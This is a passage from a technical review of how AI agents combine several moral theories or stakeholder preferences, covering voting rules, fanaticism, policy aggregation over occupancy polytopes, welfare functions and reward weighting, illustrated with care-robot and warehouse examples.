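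The algorithm doesn't always settle on a policy, because the votes depend on σᵢ, which depends on the states the agent visits, which depend on the votes. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example with two equally credible theories. On one route, the variances are 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second. The smaller variance gives the first theory the stronger vote, so the agent switches to the other route. The example is symmetrical, so the second theory then has the stronger vote, and the agent switches back and forth indefinitely. A policy that picked each route half the time would be stable, but Variance-Sarsa cannot learn one.

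Ecoffet and Lehman also found a way to change the credences without retraining. They draw new credences at random for each training episode and give them to each component's network as an extra input. Another network learns to predict σᵢ² from the credences. After training, a designer can enter new credences, and the Q-values will already reflect the resulting change in the composed agent's behaviour. This removes one drawback of training components together, although adding a new theory would still require more training.

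All these results come from tiny grid worlds with two theories and one training run per variant. For the unstable variants, the published plots show the stage of training that the researchers judged most representative. The experiments illustrate how the rules work, but they provide little evidence about how reliably a larger agent would learn to use them.

### Options that no theory supports

Variance voting satisfies unanimity and scale invariance, so it must violate some other desirable property. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this by giving the agent a "doomsday" button. Pressing it scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, far below every other option under both theories, so the agent never presses it. But adding the button makes the agent much more likely to do nothing about the trolley.

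This happens because the button increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, and dividing by the larger spread shrinks the utilitarian vote on every other option. In the single-decision version with five people on the track, diverting the trolley requires 57% credence in utilitarianism without the button and 89% with it. Nash voting avoids the problem here because its components don't use votes on an option that has no chance of winning.

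This is a practical problem for robots, because almost any robot can do something terrible. A care robot could tip hot soup over a resident, and whether its designers list that movement as an available action could affect how it weighs the television against a hot meal. The designers could remove options that every theory ranks below some other option, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this stops working as soon as one theory with a tiny credence favours the terrible option.

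### Fanaticism

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a more widely discussed weakness of MEC with the example of a firefighting robot in a burning building. The room on the right contains a person who has collapsed, and the room on the left has a 50% chance of containing four people. The robot has time to reach only one room. It has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the left room because the expected number of lives saved is higher, and 1% credence in a form of deontology with a near-absolute duty to help a person in visible danger.

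| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Go right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, and the theory with 99% of the credence has practically no influence. Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any starting set of theories and actions, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that alone determine the ranking. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k above zero.

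Two proposed alternatives are the trimmed mean and the highest median. The trimmed mean discards the most extreme scores for each action, up to a credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. With k = 0.1, the robot ignores the deontological scores and goes left. The highest median ranks actions by their median score, with each theory weighted by its credence, and is not fanatical at all.

Both remedies have a drawback. Under the highest median, a theory with more than half the credence always wins, regardless of what is at stake for the others. In the double trolley problem, 51% credence in utilitarianism would therefore be enough for the agent to push the man, as under Nash voting. The trimmed mean has a sharp cut-off. With k = 0.1, a theory with extreme scores has no influence at a credence of 9% but can determine the choice at 11%. Szabo and colleagues favour a moderate amount of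 trimming and leave the right amount to future work.

They also reject normalisation as a solution, since some theories really do treat certain acts as thousands of times worse than others. International law, for example, forbids torture whatever the consequences. This is their main disagreement with Ecoffet and Lehman. If the −10,000 is in the same unit as the −1, normalising discards information that should count. If there is no common unit, the number was arbitrary, and so was the fanatical result.

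Normalising does not fully prevent fanaticism. Suppose a theory with 1% credence is indifferent between two actions except in one step out of 10,000. Because σᵢ is averaged over all the steps, the theory's votes in that rare step are 100 times larger than those of a theory for which every step matters equally. It can outvote a theory with the other 99% of the credence. This may be reasonable, since the first theory has no influence on the other steps, but a designer should know that it can happen.

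### Credences that depend on the situation

Later researchers have questioned whether a fixed number can represent how much to trust a theory. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) send the same firefighting robot into a hospital in a blockaded country, with a patient in one room and scarce insulin in the other. The robot's credence is 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. Utilitarianism favours saving the insulin, but only because of a hasty forecast that the blockade will continue. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the utilitarian credence for that action by a reliability of 0.1, then rescale the two credences to total 100%, which leaves utilitarianism with 13% and deontology with 87%. The credences stay at 60% and 40% for saving the patient, where the forecast is simple.

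Szabo and Modgil prove that when credences in the theories differ between actions, an agent can choose an action that every theory ranks below another. In their example, one theory scores the insulin room at 1 and the patient's room at 0, and another scores them at 4 and 3, so both rank the insulin room higher. The credences in the two theories are 60% and 40% for the insulin room, which gives it a weighted total of 2.2, and 13% and 87% for the patient's room, which gives it 2.61. The robot therefore goes to the patient's room. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it need not be a fault.

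The example gives good reason to think it is one. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the insulin room and 0 for the patient's room, so the robot's choice changes. The result therefore depends on where each theory's zero is set, which doesn't matter under ordinary MEC. A designer could keep the sensible part of the proposal by lowering a theory's credence for a whole situation in which its forecasts are poor, and using the same credences for every action in that situation.

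In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences. The planner then judges each plan in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome is regrettable if it violates a theory that another plan's outcome would not have violated, and the chosen plan was more likely to violate that theory. The planner picks the plan with the lowest probability of regret. In one example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, there is nothing to regret, because the company took a known risk for a good reason. If it makes the beauty product, it may regret the lives it could have saved. The method can handle theories that don't use numbers, but the planner needs to know the possible outcomes and their probabilities,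 which a robot in a care home usually would not.

### Language models as the source of judgements

Someone has to write a choice-worthiness function for each theory, which is difficult outside simple cases like the trolley problem. Researchers have tried to get the judgements from language models instead.

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) made an early attempt in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. They fine-tuned three copies of a language model on examples labelled as utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based, divided each model's scores by their standard deviation, and added them with equal weights. The combined verdicts correlated to some extent with common-sense morality, but the individual models were not very faithful to their theories. For example, the people who labelled the utilitarian examples had rated only the well-being of the person in the story, whereas utilitarianism counts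 everyone affected.

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) fine-tuned a reinforcement learning agent that had already learned its task. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge the available actions from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. They then used a formula to merge the five sets of judgements into a reward for the agent, and added a penalty to keep it close to its original behaviour. The theories therefore vote only during training, and the result is a single policy.

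In one test, a robot crossed a grid to fetch milk and could comfort crying babies or wake sleeping ones on the way. Dubey and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, it comforted 63.1% more crying babies and woke 60.3% fewer sleeping ones, while its path was only 5.1% longer. In a driving game, the agent rescued 38.4% more people than one trained on simulated human feedback, which came from rule-following players. In the milk task, however, a simple hand-written reward did better than the language model.

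The language model also made mistakes unrelated to ethics. Its output would state that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking the baby was wrong, then recommend going right because the milk was in that direction, even when going up would have brought the robot just as close. In the driving game, the consequentialist prompt tended to lead to inaction and to fewer rescues than the other prompts. This is odd because consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes, and it suggests that naming a theory in a prompt does not reliably produce that theory's judgements.

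The merging formula is questionable as a voting rule. Engineers developed it to combine sensor readings, and it gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the rest. This makes sense for sensors, because one that conflicts with four others is probably broken. But a moral theory that conflicts with four others may be the only one that accounts for a problem, and under the principle of proportional say, the conflict would not reduce its influence. Dubey and colleagues found that the formula did better on most measures than majority voting, averaging or taking the highest judgement, but they counted babies and rescues and did not test whether each theory had a fair say.

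Better-trained components may help. *MoralReason* (2025), by Zhiyu An and Wan Du, uses reinforcement learning to teach language models to apply one named framework to new dilemmas, rewarding both the decision and the reasoning behind it. Its training data add utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning to 680 ambiguous scenarios. But according to *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), models that reward themselves for moral argumentation become decisive but pliable. Such a component would be a poor voter, since its vote could depend on how someone described the situation.

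### Choosing a rule

The rules differ even on a simple case. The table shows the action each one selects in the double trolley problem with five people on the main track and 51% credence in utilitarianism, again treated as a single decision.

| Rule | Choice | Choice if deontological scores are ten times larger | Can an extra option that every theory ranks last change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
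| MEC | Divert | Do nothing | No |
| Variance voting | Divert | Divert | Yes |
| Nash voting | Push | Push | No |
| Highest median | Push | Push | No |

A builder should first find out whether the theories can share a scale. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking experts to score actions directly, or inferring the scale from what experts say the agent should do in a range of cases. If the answers are reasonably consistent, MEC is the best choice, because it allows compromise, takes the stakes into account and is unaffected by irrelevant options. The builder should then look for decisions in which a theory with low credence determines the outcome, and trim the scores if the experts would not accept those decisions.

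If no common scale emerges, variance voting is the better default for a robot that lives among people, since people usually value a compromise everyone can tolerate more than a narrow victory. It especially suits learned norms, because demonstrations do not fix the scale of a norm reward. However, the builder has to choose the list of actions carefully, and should rerun the votes without some of the unused actions to see whether the decisions change. Because the situations used to calculate σᵢ determine what counts as high stakes, they should also resemble those the robot will meet.

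Nash voting makes sense only if the builder cannot control the list of actions and the agent will make many decisions on one budget. Even then, it may never train properly. The highest median is suitable if the main danger is that somebody has entered an extremely large number, and if the builder can accept that a majority will always win.

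## Choosing one policy that is fair to many stakeholders

The voting rules above select one action at a time. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) instead proposes a single vote over complete policies. Several people share an environment but have different reward functions, and the aim is to find one policy that is fair to all of them. The result must not depend on the scale of anyone's reward or on a constant added to it, because inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) cannot determine either.

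An environment with 243 states and six actions has 6²⁴³, or about 10¹⁸⁹, deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. That is too many for each person to rank so that an ordinary voting rule could choose one. Alamdari and colleagues therefore treat policies as points in a geometric shape, and measure parts of the shape instead of counting policies.

### The space of all policies

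A policy's occupancy measure can be written as the long-run share of steps in which the agent takes each action in each state. Multiplying each share by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results gives the policy's average reward per step.

Suppose the care robot is always in either the lounge or the kitchen. In the lounge, it can stay and keep the residents company, or leave for the kitchen. In the kitchen, it washes up for one step and then returns.

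| Policy | Staying in the lounge | Leaving the lounge | Washing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always leave | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of the two occupancy measures | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average of the two sets of action probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last two rows are different policies. Averaging the action probabilities makes the robot stay with probability 1/2 at each step in the lounge. Because each departure also uses up a step in the kitchen, the robot stays on only a third of all steps. To produce the third row, it has to stay with probability 2/3 when in the lounge (half of all steps, divided by the three quarters it spends there). A resident who receives a reward of 1 for each step of company averages 1 per step under the first policy and 0 under the second. Averaging the occupancy measures gives that resident 1/2, halfway between the two, but averaging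 the action probabilities gives 1/3.

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but with any number of dimensions. Three requirements define it: no share is negative, the shares add up to 1, and the agent enters each state as often as it leaves. In the example, the polytope is a line segment from "always stay" to "always leave".

### Volume in place of rank

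Ranking a candidate third out of ten means preferring it to seven others. The policies in a polytope can't be counted, so Alamdari and colleagues define a policy's rank for a given person as the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies no better for that person. This is also the probability that a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope would be no better. On the line, volume is length, so a resident who wants company ranks "always stay" at 100%, the halfway policy at 50% and the coin-tossing policy at 33%.

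Rescaling a person's reward or adding a constant leaves these ranks unchanged, so the problem of incomparable scales disappears.

Several voting rules then carry over:

- **Proportional veto core.** A group that makes up a certain share of the parties can veto the same share of the policies. It blocks a policy if all its members prefer a set of other policies that fills more than the remaining share of the volume. The core consists of the policies that no group can block.
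- **Quantile fairness.** A policy is q-quantile fair if every party ranks it at q or higher. The max-quantile rule picks a policy with the highest possible q.
- **Approval.** A party approves of every policy that it ranks at α or higher, and the policy with the most approvals wins. With α = 1, each party approves only of its favourites, which is plurality voting.
- **Borda count.** The policy with the highest total of the parties' ranks wins.

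Suppose two residents each get a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends keeping them company, and a third gets 1 for every step it spends washing up. The robot can spend at most half its time washing up.

| Rule | Time spent washing up | Same, if the third resident's reward is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0% | 50% |
| Highest reward for the worst-off resident | 33% | 8% |
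| Plurality | 0% | 0% |
| Borda count | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional veto core | 17% | 17% |
| Max-quantile | 25% | 25% |

The change of scale does not affect the result of any of the four voting rules, but the rules treat the third resident differently. Plurality and Borda give that resident nothing. The veto core gives one person in three a third of what they could possibly get. If the number of residents who wanted company rose from two to 99, the robot would wash up only 0.5% of the time under the veto core. Under the max-quantile rule it would still wash up 25% of the time, because that rule does not take into account how many people hold each view. This suits parties with equal standing, such as two organisations, but it is hard to defend when each party is one person.

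The veto core can also contain very unequal policies. To find a policy in the core, Alamdari and colleagues have the n parties take turns striking out the remaining policies they like least, each removing about 1/n of the original volume. Suppose three residents each want all of a robot's time, which can be divided in any proportion. The first resident strikes out every policy that gives them less than 18%, and the second strikes out every policy that gives them less than 24%. The third then strikes out nearly everything left, keeping a policy that gives them 58%. An equal split is also in the core, but this procedure would not find it.

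### Why some policy always ranks above 37% for everyone

Some policy is always at least 1/e-quantile fair (1/e is about 36.8%), no matter how many parties there are or how much they disagree. The proof uses the centroid, the point on which the polytope would balance if it were solid. A party's expected reward changes at a constant rate in any direction across the polytope. The policies it likes as much as the centroid therefore form a flat cut through the centroid, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of such a shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so every party ranks the centroid at or above the 1/e quantile.

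The guarantee is 1/2 for a line and 4/9 for a triangle. For a shape with d dimensions it is (d/(d + 1))ᵈ, which falls towards 1/e as d grows. No better general guarantee is possible. If an agent has ℓ actions in a single state and each of ℓ parties objects to a different one, every policy takes some action at least 1/ℓ of the time. The party that objects to that action ranks the policy at ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)ˡ⁻¹ at most, where the exponent is ℓ − 1. (The published proof uses parties that each want a different action, which doesn't reach the limit. With three such parties, an equal split ranks at 5/9 for everyone, not 4/9.)

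Quantile fairness is easier to guarantee when an agent can blend policies. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) introduced this kind of fairness for goods that cannot be split, and its guarantee of 1/(2e) for arbitrary preferences assumed a conjecture about families of sets. In *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible*, Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026) raised that guarantee to 1/e, still assuming a version of the conjecture. Without it, they proved a guarantee only for a weaker standard, in which people compare their share with a random bundle containing fewer goods.

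The centroid is a poor choice of policy because it ignores what the stakeholders want. The max-quantile algorithm instead searches for the highest q at which some policy gives every stakeholder the reward that q requires. Each step of the search tests one value of q by solving a linear program, which is quick once the required rewards are known.

Approval voting is harder. Up to α = 1/e, everyone can approve of the same policy. Above α = 7/8, finding the winner is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For plurality, even finding a policy guaranteed to get a fixed fraction of the maximum number of approvals is NP-hard. The proof represents each party as a point in a network, and each link as a state in which the two linked parties want different actions. One policy can be optimal for a whole group only if no two members are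 linked, so finding the plurality winner means finding the largest group of unlinked points, a well-known hard problem.

Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the policy with the highest Borda score is also NP-hard, but they have not proved it. A max-quantile policy can partly substitute for it. If every party ranks a policy at q or higher, its Borda score is at least q times the best possible score, because no rank can exceed 1.

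### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector responsible for five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step, the inspector can visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. An unvisited warehouse moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Each party loses 1 point per inspection and much more for each incident at a warehouse it values. The researchers multiplied each party's incident penalties by a random factor to imitate rewards with incomparable scales.

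The experiments covered two scenarios, with ten random instances of each. In one, five parties each valued a different warehouse. In the other, ten parties each valued a random subset of the warehouses. The scoring rescaled each party's return so that 0 was the worst it could get and 1 the best, and then applied two measures.

The Gini index measures inequality as the sum of the differences in return between all pairs of parties, counting each pair twice, divided by 2n times the total return, where n is the number of parties. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it is zero if any party gets nothing. Two parties with returns of 0.9 and 0.1 have a Gini index of 0.4 and a Nash welfare of 0.3. If both get 0.5, the Gini index is 0 and the Nash welfare is 0.5.

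| Rule | Gini, 5 parties | Nash, 5 parties | Gini, 10 parties | Nash, 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80%-approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90%-approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

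The max-quantile rule gave the most equal results in both scenarios. With ten parties, Borda had the highest Nash welfare, but standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03 make the ranking of the four voting rules on that measure uncertain. Borda did far better here than in the washing-up example, although nothing in the rule protects a minority.

The first two rules were at a disadvantage because they used the randomly scaled rewards, while both measures used the rescaled returns. The experiment confirms that these rules go wrong when scales are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that voting does better than rescaling the rewards first and then adding them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) takes this simpler approach, scaling each stakeholder's vector of preference weights to the same length before averaging the vectors. The experiment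 also didn't include a rule that maximises Nash welfare directly, which by definition would have scored highest on that measure.

An outcome can also score better on an inequality measure while being worse for everyone. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome in which two people have losses of 1 and 2 with one in which each has a loss of 3. The second has the better Gini index (0 against 1/6), although both people are worse off.

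### Is volume a fair measure?

In a large space of policies, a policy with a high rank may be only slightly better than average. Suppose the robot meets 243 equally common situations, has two actions in each, and cannot affect which situation comes next. A resident has a favourite action in every situation. A random policy gives that resident about half of the maximum reward, with a standard deviation of 1/54 of that maximum. A policy that gives 55% of the maximum is therefore 2.7 standard deviations above average, and the resident ranks it above about 99.6% of all policies.

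The 1/e guarantee would give this resident slightly less than half of the maximum. Much better policies all have ranks so close to 100% that the ranks barely distinguish them. These ranks are also hard to estimate. For the warehouse experiment, the researchers sampled 500,000 random policies and fitted a curve to each party's returns. For this resident, the best of 500,000 random policies would typically reach only about 59% of the maximum, so the ranks of good policies would depend mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

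Volume also depends on how engineers describe the robot's actions. Suppose they split "stay in the lounge" into "stay on the left" and "stay on the right", and nobody cares which side the robot is on. The polytope becomes a triangle, with most of its area near "always stay". For the residents who want company, a policy must now provide more of it to rank above half of the others. The max-quantile rule therefore cuts the time for washing up from 25% to about 15%, even though people's wishes and what the robot can do for them are unchanged.

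Social choice theorists call such duplicates clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that near-duplicates distort the results of standard methods for training language models on human feedback. One remedy is to give similar options less weight, but good weights are hard to design. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) found that an earlier weighting scheme could give very different weights to options that were almost the same.

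Removing the influence of duplicates can also be wrong. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a language model drafts statements for a group to agree on, producing 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If a voting rule treats the 99 neutral drafts as a single option, a slight majority can make the insulting one win, whereas the minority can veto it if the rule counts them separately.

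Chooi and colleagues apply the proportional veto core to such statements and replace volume with an openly chosen probability distribution, which they acknowledge must be broadly acceptable to the voters. Their algorithm draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that voter's least favourite, until one is left. The sample size depends on the precision required, but not on the number of voters. Engineers could do the same with policies, and would need only a simulator to estimate each policy's value to each party. But policies sampled at random in a large environment would all be bad, including the winner, so engineers would have to start from a distribution of reasonably competent policies.

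Giving all options equal weight can also lead to a poor choice. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) studies elections in which a candidate is worse for a voter the farther apart they are. With equal weights, the total distance between voters and a candidate in the veto core can be up to 2m − 1 times the lowest possible, where m is the number of candidates. This gives no limit when there are infinitely many policies. Weighting candidates by their first-choice votes limits the ratio to 3, but the core may then include a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Rossi fixes this by adding a tiny weight to every candidate.

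### What the method needs to know

Policy aggregation computes a new policy from the parties' reward functions, using their existing policies only as evidence of those rewards. The robot then runs this single policy, without an arbiter or component policies. This avoids the errors that arise when components assume different futures, because every party evaluates the same policy. However, nobody can tell from a log whose policy was in control, and the policy must be recalculated when a new resident arrives or a preference changes. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the need for recalculation by training a set of fair policies for different preference weights, from which users can choose later.

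Engineers must also know the transition probabilities, because they determine the shape of the polytope. Knowing them is realistic for a warehouse simulator but not for a lounge full of people. In the experiment, running the rules took less than ten minutes per instance and the sampling took less than two hours. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will require better algorithms.

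They also assume that IRL has recovered each reward accurately. Their rules can handle errors in a reward's scale, but not the other ambiguity of IRL, which is that rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well can rank the remaining policies very differently.

People might also misstate their preferences to get a better result. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that no reasonable rule can prevent this. But they point out that manipulating the result would be difficult when the rewards come from IRL, since people would have to change how they behave and not just what they report.

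### Welfare functions as an alternative

Hall and colleagues approach the same problem from control engineering. They ask designers to decide first which comparisons between people are meaningful, and then derive the rule from that decision.

| What the designer can compare between people | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Only who is worse off | Do the best for the worst-off person |
| Gains and losses, but not overall levels | Maximise a weighted sum |
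| Gains, losses and levels | Maximise the average, adjusted for inequality |
| Nothing, because each person has a separate scale | Maximise the product of everyone's gains over a fallback |

The last row applies to learned norms and to most rewards recovered by IRL. When scales are incomparable, conditions similar to those in Arrow's theorem allow only dictatorship, unless the rule may also use one fixed fallback outcome, in which case they allow only the Nash product. Alamdari and colleagues reject welfare functions of this kind because adding a constant to a reward can change the result. Measuring each reward as a gain over the fallback solves this, since the constant cancels out.

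In the washing-up example, suppose the fallback is a robot that is switched off, which is worth 0 to everyone. The Nash product is then highest when the robot spends 17% of its time washing up, the same as under the veto core. Splitting "stay" into two actions makes no difference, because the rule does not refer to any other policies. But if someone else would wash up 10% of the time with the robot switched off, the third resident's gains are measured from that level, and the answer rises to 23%.

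For a care home, the Nash product looks like the better choice. Residents can discuss what would happen without the robot, but hardly the volume of a polytope. A test in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also favours it. Simulated agents with different preferences chose a sequence of words, and no group could block the policy with the highest Nash welfare, however polarised the agents were. The policy with the highest sum became easy to block. (Blocking here concerns expected rewards, not shares of volume.)

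The Nash product has its own drawback, which is that it can give risk-averse people a smaller share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with two people dividing a pie. One person's utility equals their share, and the other is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of theirs. The Nash product gives the first person two thirds of the pie, because the risk-averse person gains a lot from a small slice and less from each further one. A cautious resident could lose out in the same way.

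### Fair on average or fair in practice

An occupancy measure records averages, so a policy that looks fair in the polytope can still treat people unequally on a particular day. Hall and colleagues show how much this matters using an example with two people and a chore that comes up twice. If one person does the chore alone, their cost is 10 and the other person's is 0. If they share it, each has a cost of 8. The table shows the worst-off person's cost measured in four ways, depending on whether the criterion judges each chore separately or both together, and whether it uses each person's expected cost or the costs that actually arise.

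| Plan | Each chore, expected costs | Each chore, actual costs | Both chores, expected costs | Both chores, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Policy aggregation uses expected totals, as in the third column, so it treats taking turns and tossing coins as equally good. But tossing coins gives both chores to the same person half the time.

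A robot can correct for bad luck only if it keeps track of how much reward each party has received. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the fairest policy in this sense generally cannot depend on the current state alone. It adds each party's accumulated reward to the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, though a much larger one.

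Hall and colleagues simulated a week in which an operator divided 13 buses between a city and a suburb. City demand varied at random. Policies based on expected totals gave the two areas nearly equal benefits in a typical week, but left a large gap when demand was high every day. A policy that tracked past benefits greatly reduced the gap in both cases. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) similarly argues that when people vote on a rule that an organisation will use many times, the rule should treat groups of voters proportionally over the whole series of decisions, not just reflect their views on the day of the vote.

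Fairness on average is much easier to achieve when the parties are interchangeable. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies systems such as taxi fleets, in which many participants compete for shared resources. It considers any fairness measure that never falls when someone gains, favours equality, doesn't depend on which participant gets which amount, and equals c when everyone gets c. If the participants have identical rewards and circumstances, an engineer can ignore the fairness measure and maximise the average reward, as long as the policy doesn't depend on which participant is which.

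This is because randomly reassigning the participants' roles under any policy leaves the average reward unchanged but makes everyone's expected reward equal to it. Since the measure favours equality, no other policy with that average can score higher, so only raising the average can improve the score.

A care home could use this result to share the robot's time among residents with the same needs, by maximising the total benefit and drawing lots for the roles. The result does not help when one resident wants company and another wants clean dishes, because those residents are not interchangeable. Even when residents have the same needs, drawing lots gives them only equal chances, so one of them could still be unlucky all week.

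## When to combine rewards or rank norms instead

Engineers who still have the reward functions, and not just the finished policies, can train a single policy on all of them. That policy can learn compromises that none of the separately trained policies would produce, and its Q-values estimate future reward under the policy the robot will actually follow. But the engineers must decide how to balance the objectives before the robot starts work, either by weighting the rewards or by ranking the norms. Weighting is common. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of the field, found that many methods add ethics as another reward alongside profit or efficiency.

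### Learning the weights by asking

*MORAL* (Peschl et al., 2022) learns the weights from a person's preferences. It first runs adversarial IRL separately on each group of demonstrators, which gives one norm reward per group. The weights apply to these rewards and the ordinary task reward, and the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over their possible values. It repeatedly trains the agent for a while on the average weights under that distribution, shows a person two recordings of the agent's behaviour, asks which is better, and updates the distribution.

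The update assumes that people usually prefer the recording with the higher weighted reward. If the two recordings have weighted totals R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). On one trip of the meal round, cutting across earns 9 more points of meal reward than going round, but 6 fewer of norm reward. Suppose two weightings are equally likely at first: 0.6 for the meal and 0.4 for the norm, or 0.3 and 0.7. Cutting across is 3 points better under the first weighting and 1.5 points worse under the second. If a resident prefers the recording in which the robot goes round, the probability of the second weighting rises from 50% to 95%.

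If both rewards were ten times larger, the same answer would make the second weighting practically certain, and one careless answer would be almost impossible to correct. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each learned reward by the total it gives an agent that imitates the demonstrators it was learned from. The choice of units then matters much less than in a hand-weighted sum, because the person's answers determine how much each reward counts relative to the others. To ask fewer questions, the algorithm picks the pair of recordings that should rule out the most weightings whichever way the person answers.

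They tested the method on two grid worlds. In the emergency task, which resembles the burning warehouse of Peschl's 2021 experiment, the agent has 75 steps to escort six lost people and use a fire extinguisher. The demonstrations came from an agent trained only to save people. A simulated judge compared recordings and preferred the one that saved more people or, in a tie, the one with more time at the extinguisher. After 25 answers from the judge, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. Even after 1,000 answers, a standard method that learns one reward from preferences alone saved 5.62 people and spent only about 12 steps there. But that method also had no demonstrations and could make no real use of the task reward, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the number of questions affects the results.

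In the larger delivery task, the agent had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, with vases in the way. One set of demonstrations showed helping and the other showed cleaning, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues varied the ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning that the judge wanted. After 25 answers from the judge, the agent's behaviour mostly came close to that ratio.

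All the demonstrators shared a norm against breaking vases, and both learned rewards discouraged it. No combination of positive weights on those two rewards could reverse this, so an agent trained on them still broke fewer vases over time, even when the judge deliberately favoured recordings with more broken vases. But the delivery reward did not depend on vases, so agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more. A shared norm is safe from the judge's preferences only if every reward in the sum supports it.

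No human answered questions in these experiments. The agent matched the desired ratios much less closely when 10% of the answers were random, and residents would probably be less consistent than that. Somebody also has to choose who answers, because the method finds one person's preferred trade-off, which may not be fair. Peschl and colleagues note two further drawbacks compared with policy orchestration. The finished agent is harder to interpret, and a new agent trained on the learned rewards performed worse, which suggests that those rewards work best for the agent trained alongside them.

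Like policy aggregation, any method that adds weighted rewards depends only on averages, as *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out. If the meals are equally good, no choice of weights favours a robot that blocks the television once a day over one that blocks it seven times every Sunday.

### Giving the norm enough weight to win

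Sometimes the builder doesn't want a trade-off. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, look for a weight on the ethical reward large enough to make the best policy ethical. They call this ethical embedding. Their running example is an agent that finds rubbish blocking its way to work. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit somebody, or carry it to a bin.

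On the meal round, always cutting across is worth 16 − 8w, where w is the weight on the norm reward, and always going round is worth 4, so the robot goes round if w is above 1.5. Doubling the norm reward halves that threshold to 0.75, so the calculation cancels out the arbitrary choice of units. It does this by giving the norm absolute priority, so if hot food were worth a thousand times more, the algorithm would return a larger weight and the robot would still go round.

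An agent that gives its duties absolute priority can still pursue other goals flexibly. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an embedded agent with duties not to push people and to rescue anyone who fell into the water. The agent needed an ethical weight of 3.56 to behave well from every state. It learned that it could often finish other tasks first and still reach the person in time, and it anticipated when someone walking along the shore would fall in.

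The guarantee requires that some policy can respect every norm while acting as commendably as possible. It also requires a correctly written ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reject learning that reward from observation alone when a norm must hold without exception, because observed behaviour reflects people's habits as well as their ethics. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several moral values at once.

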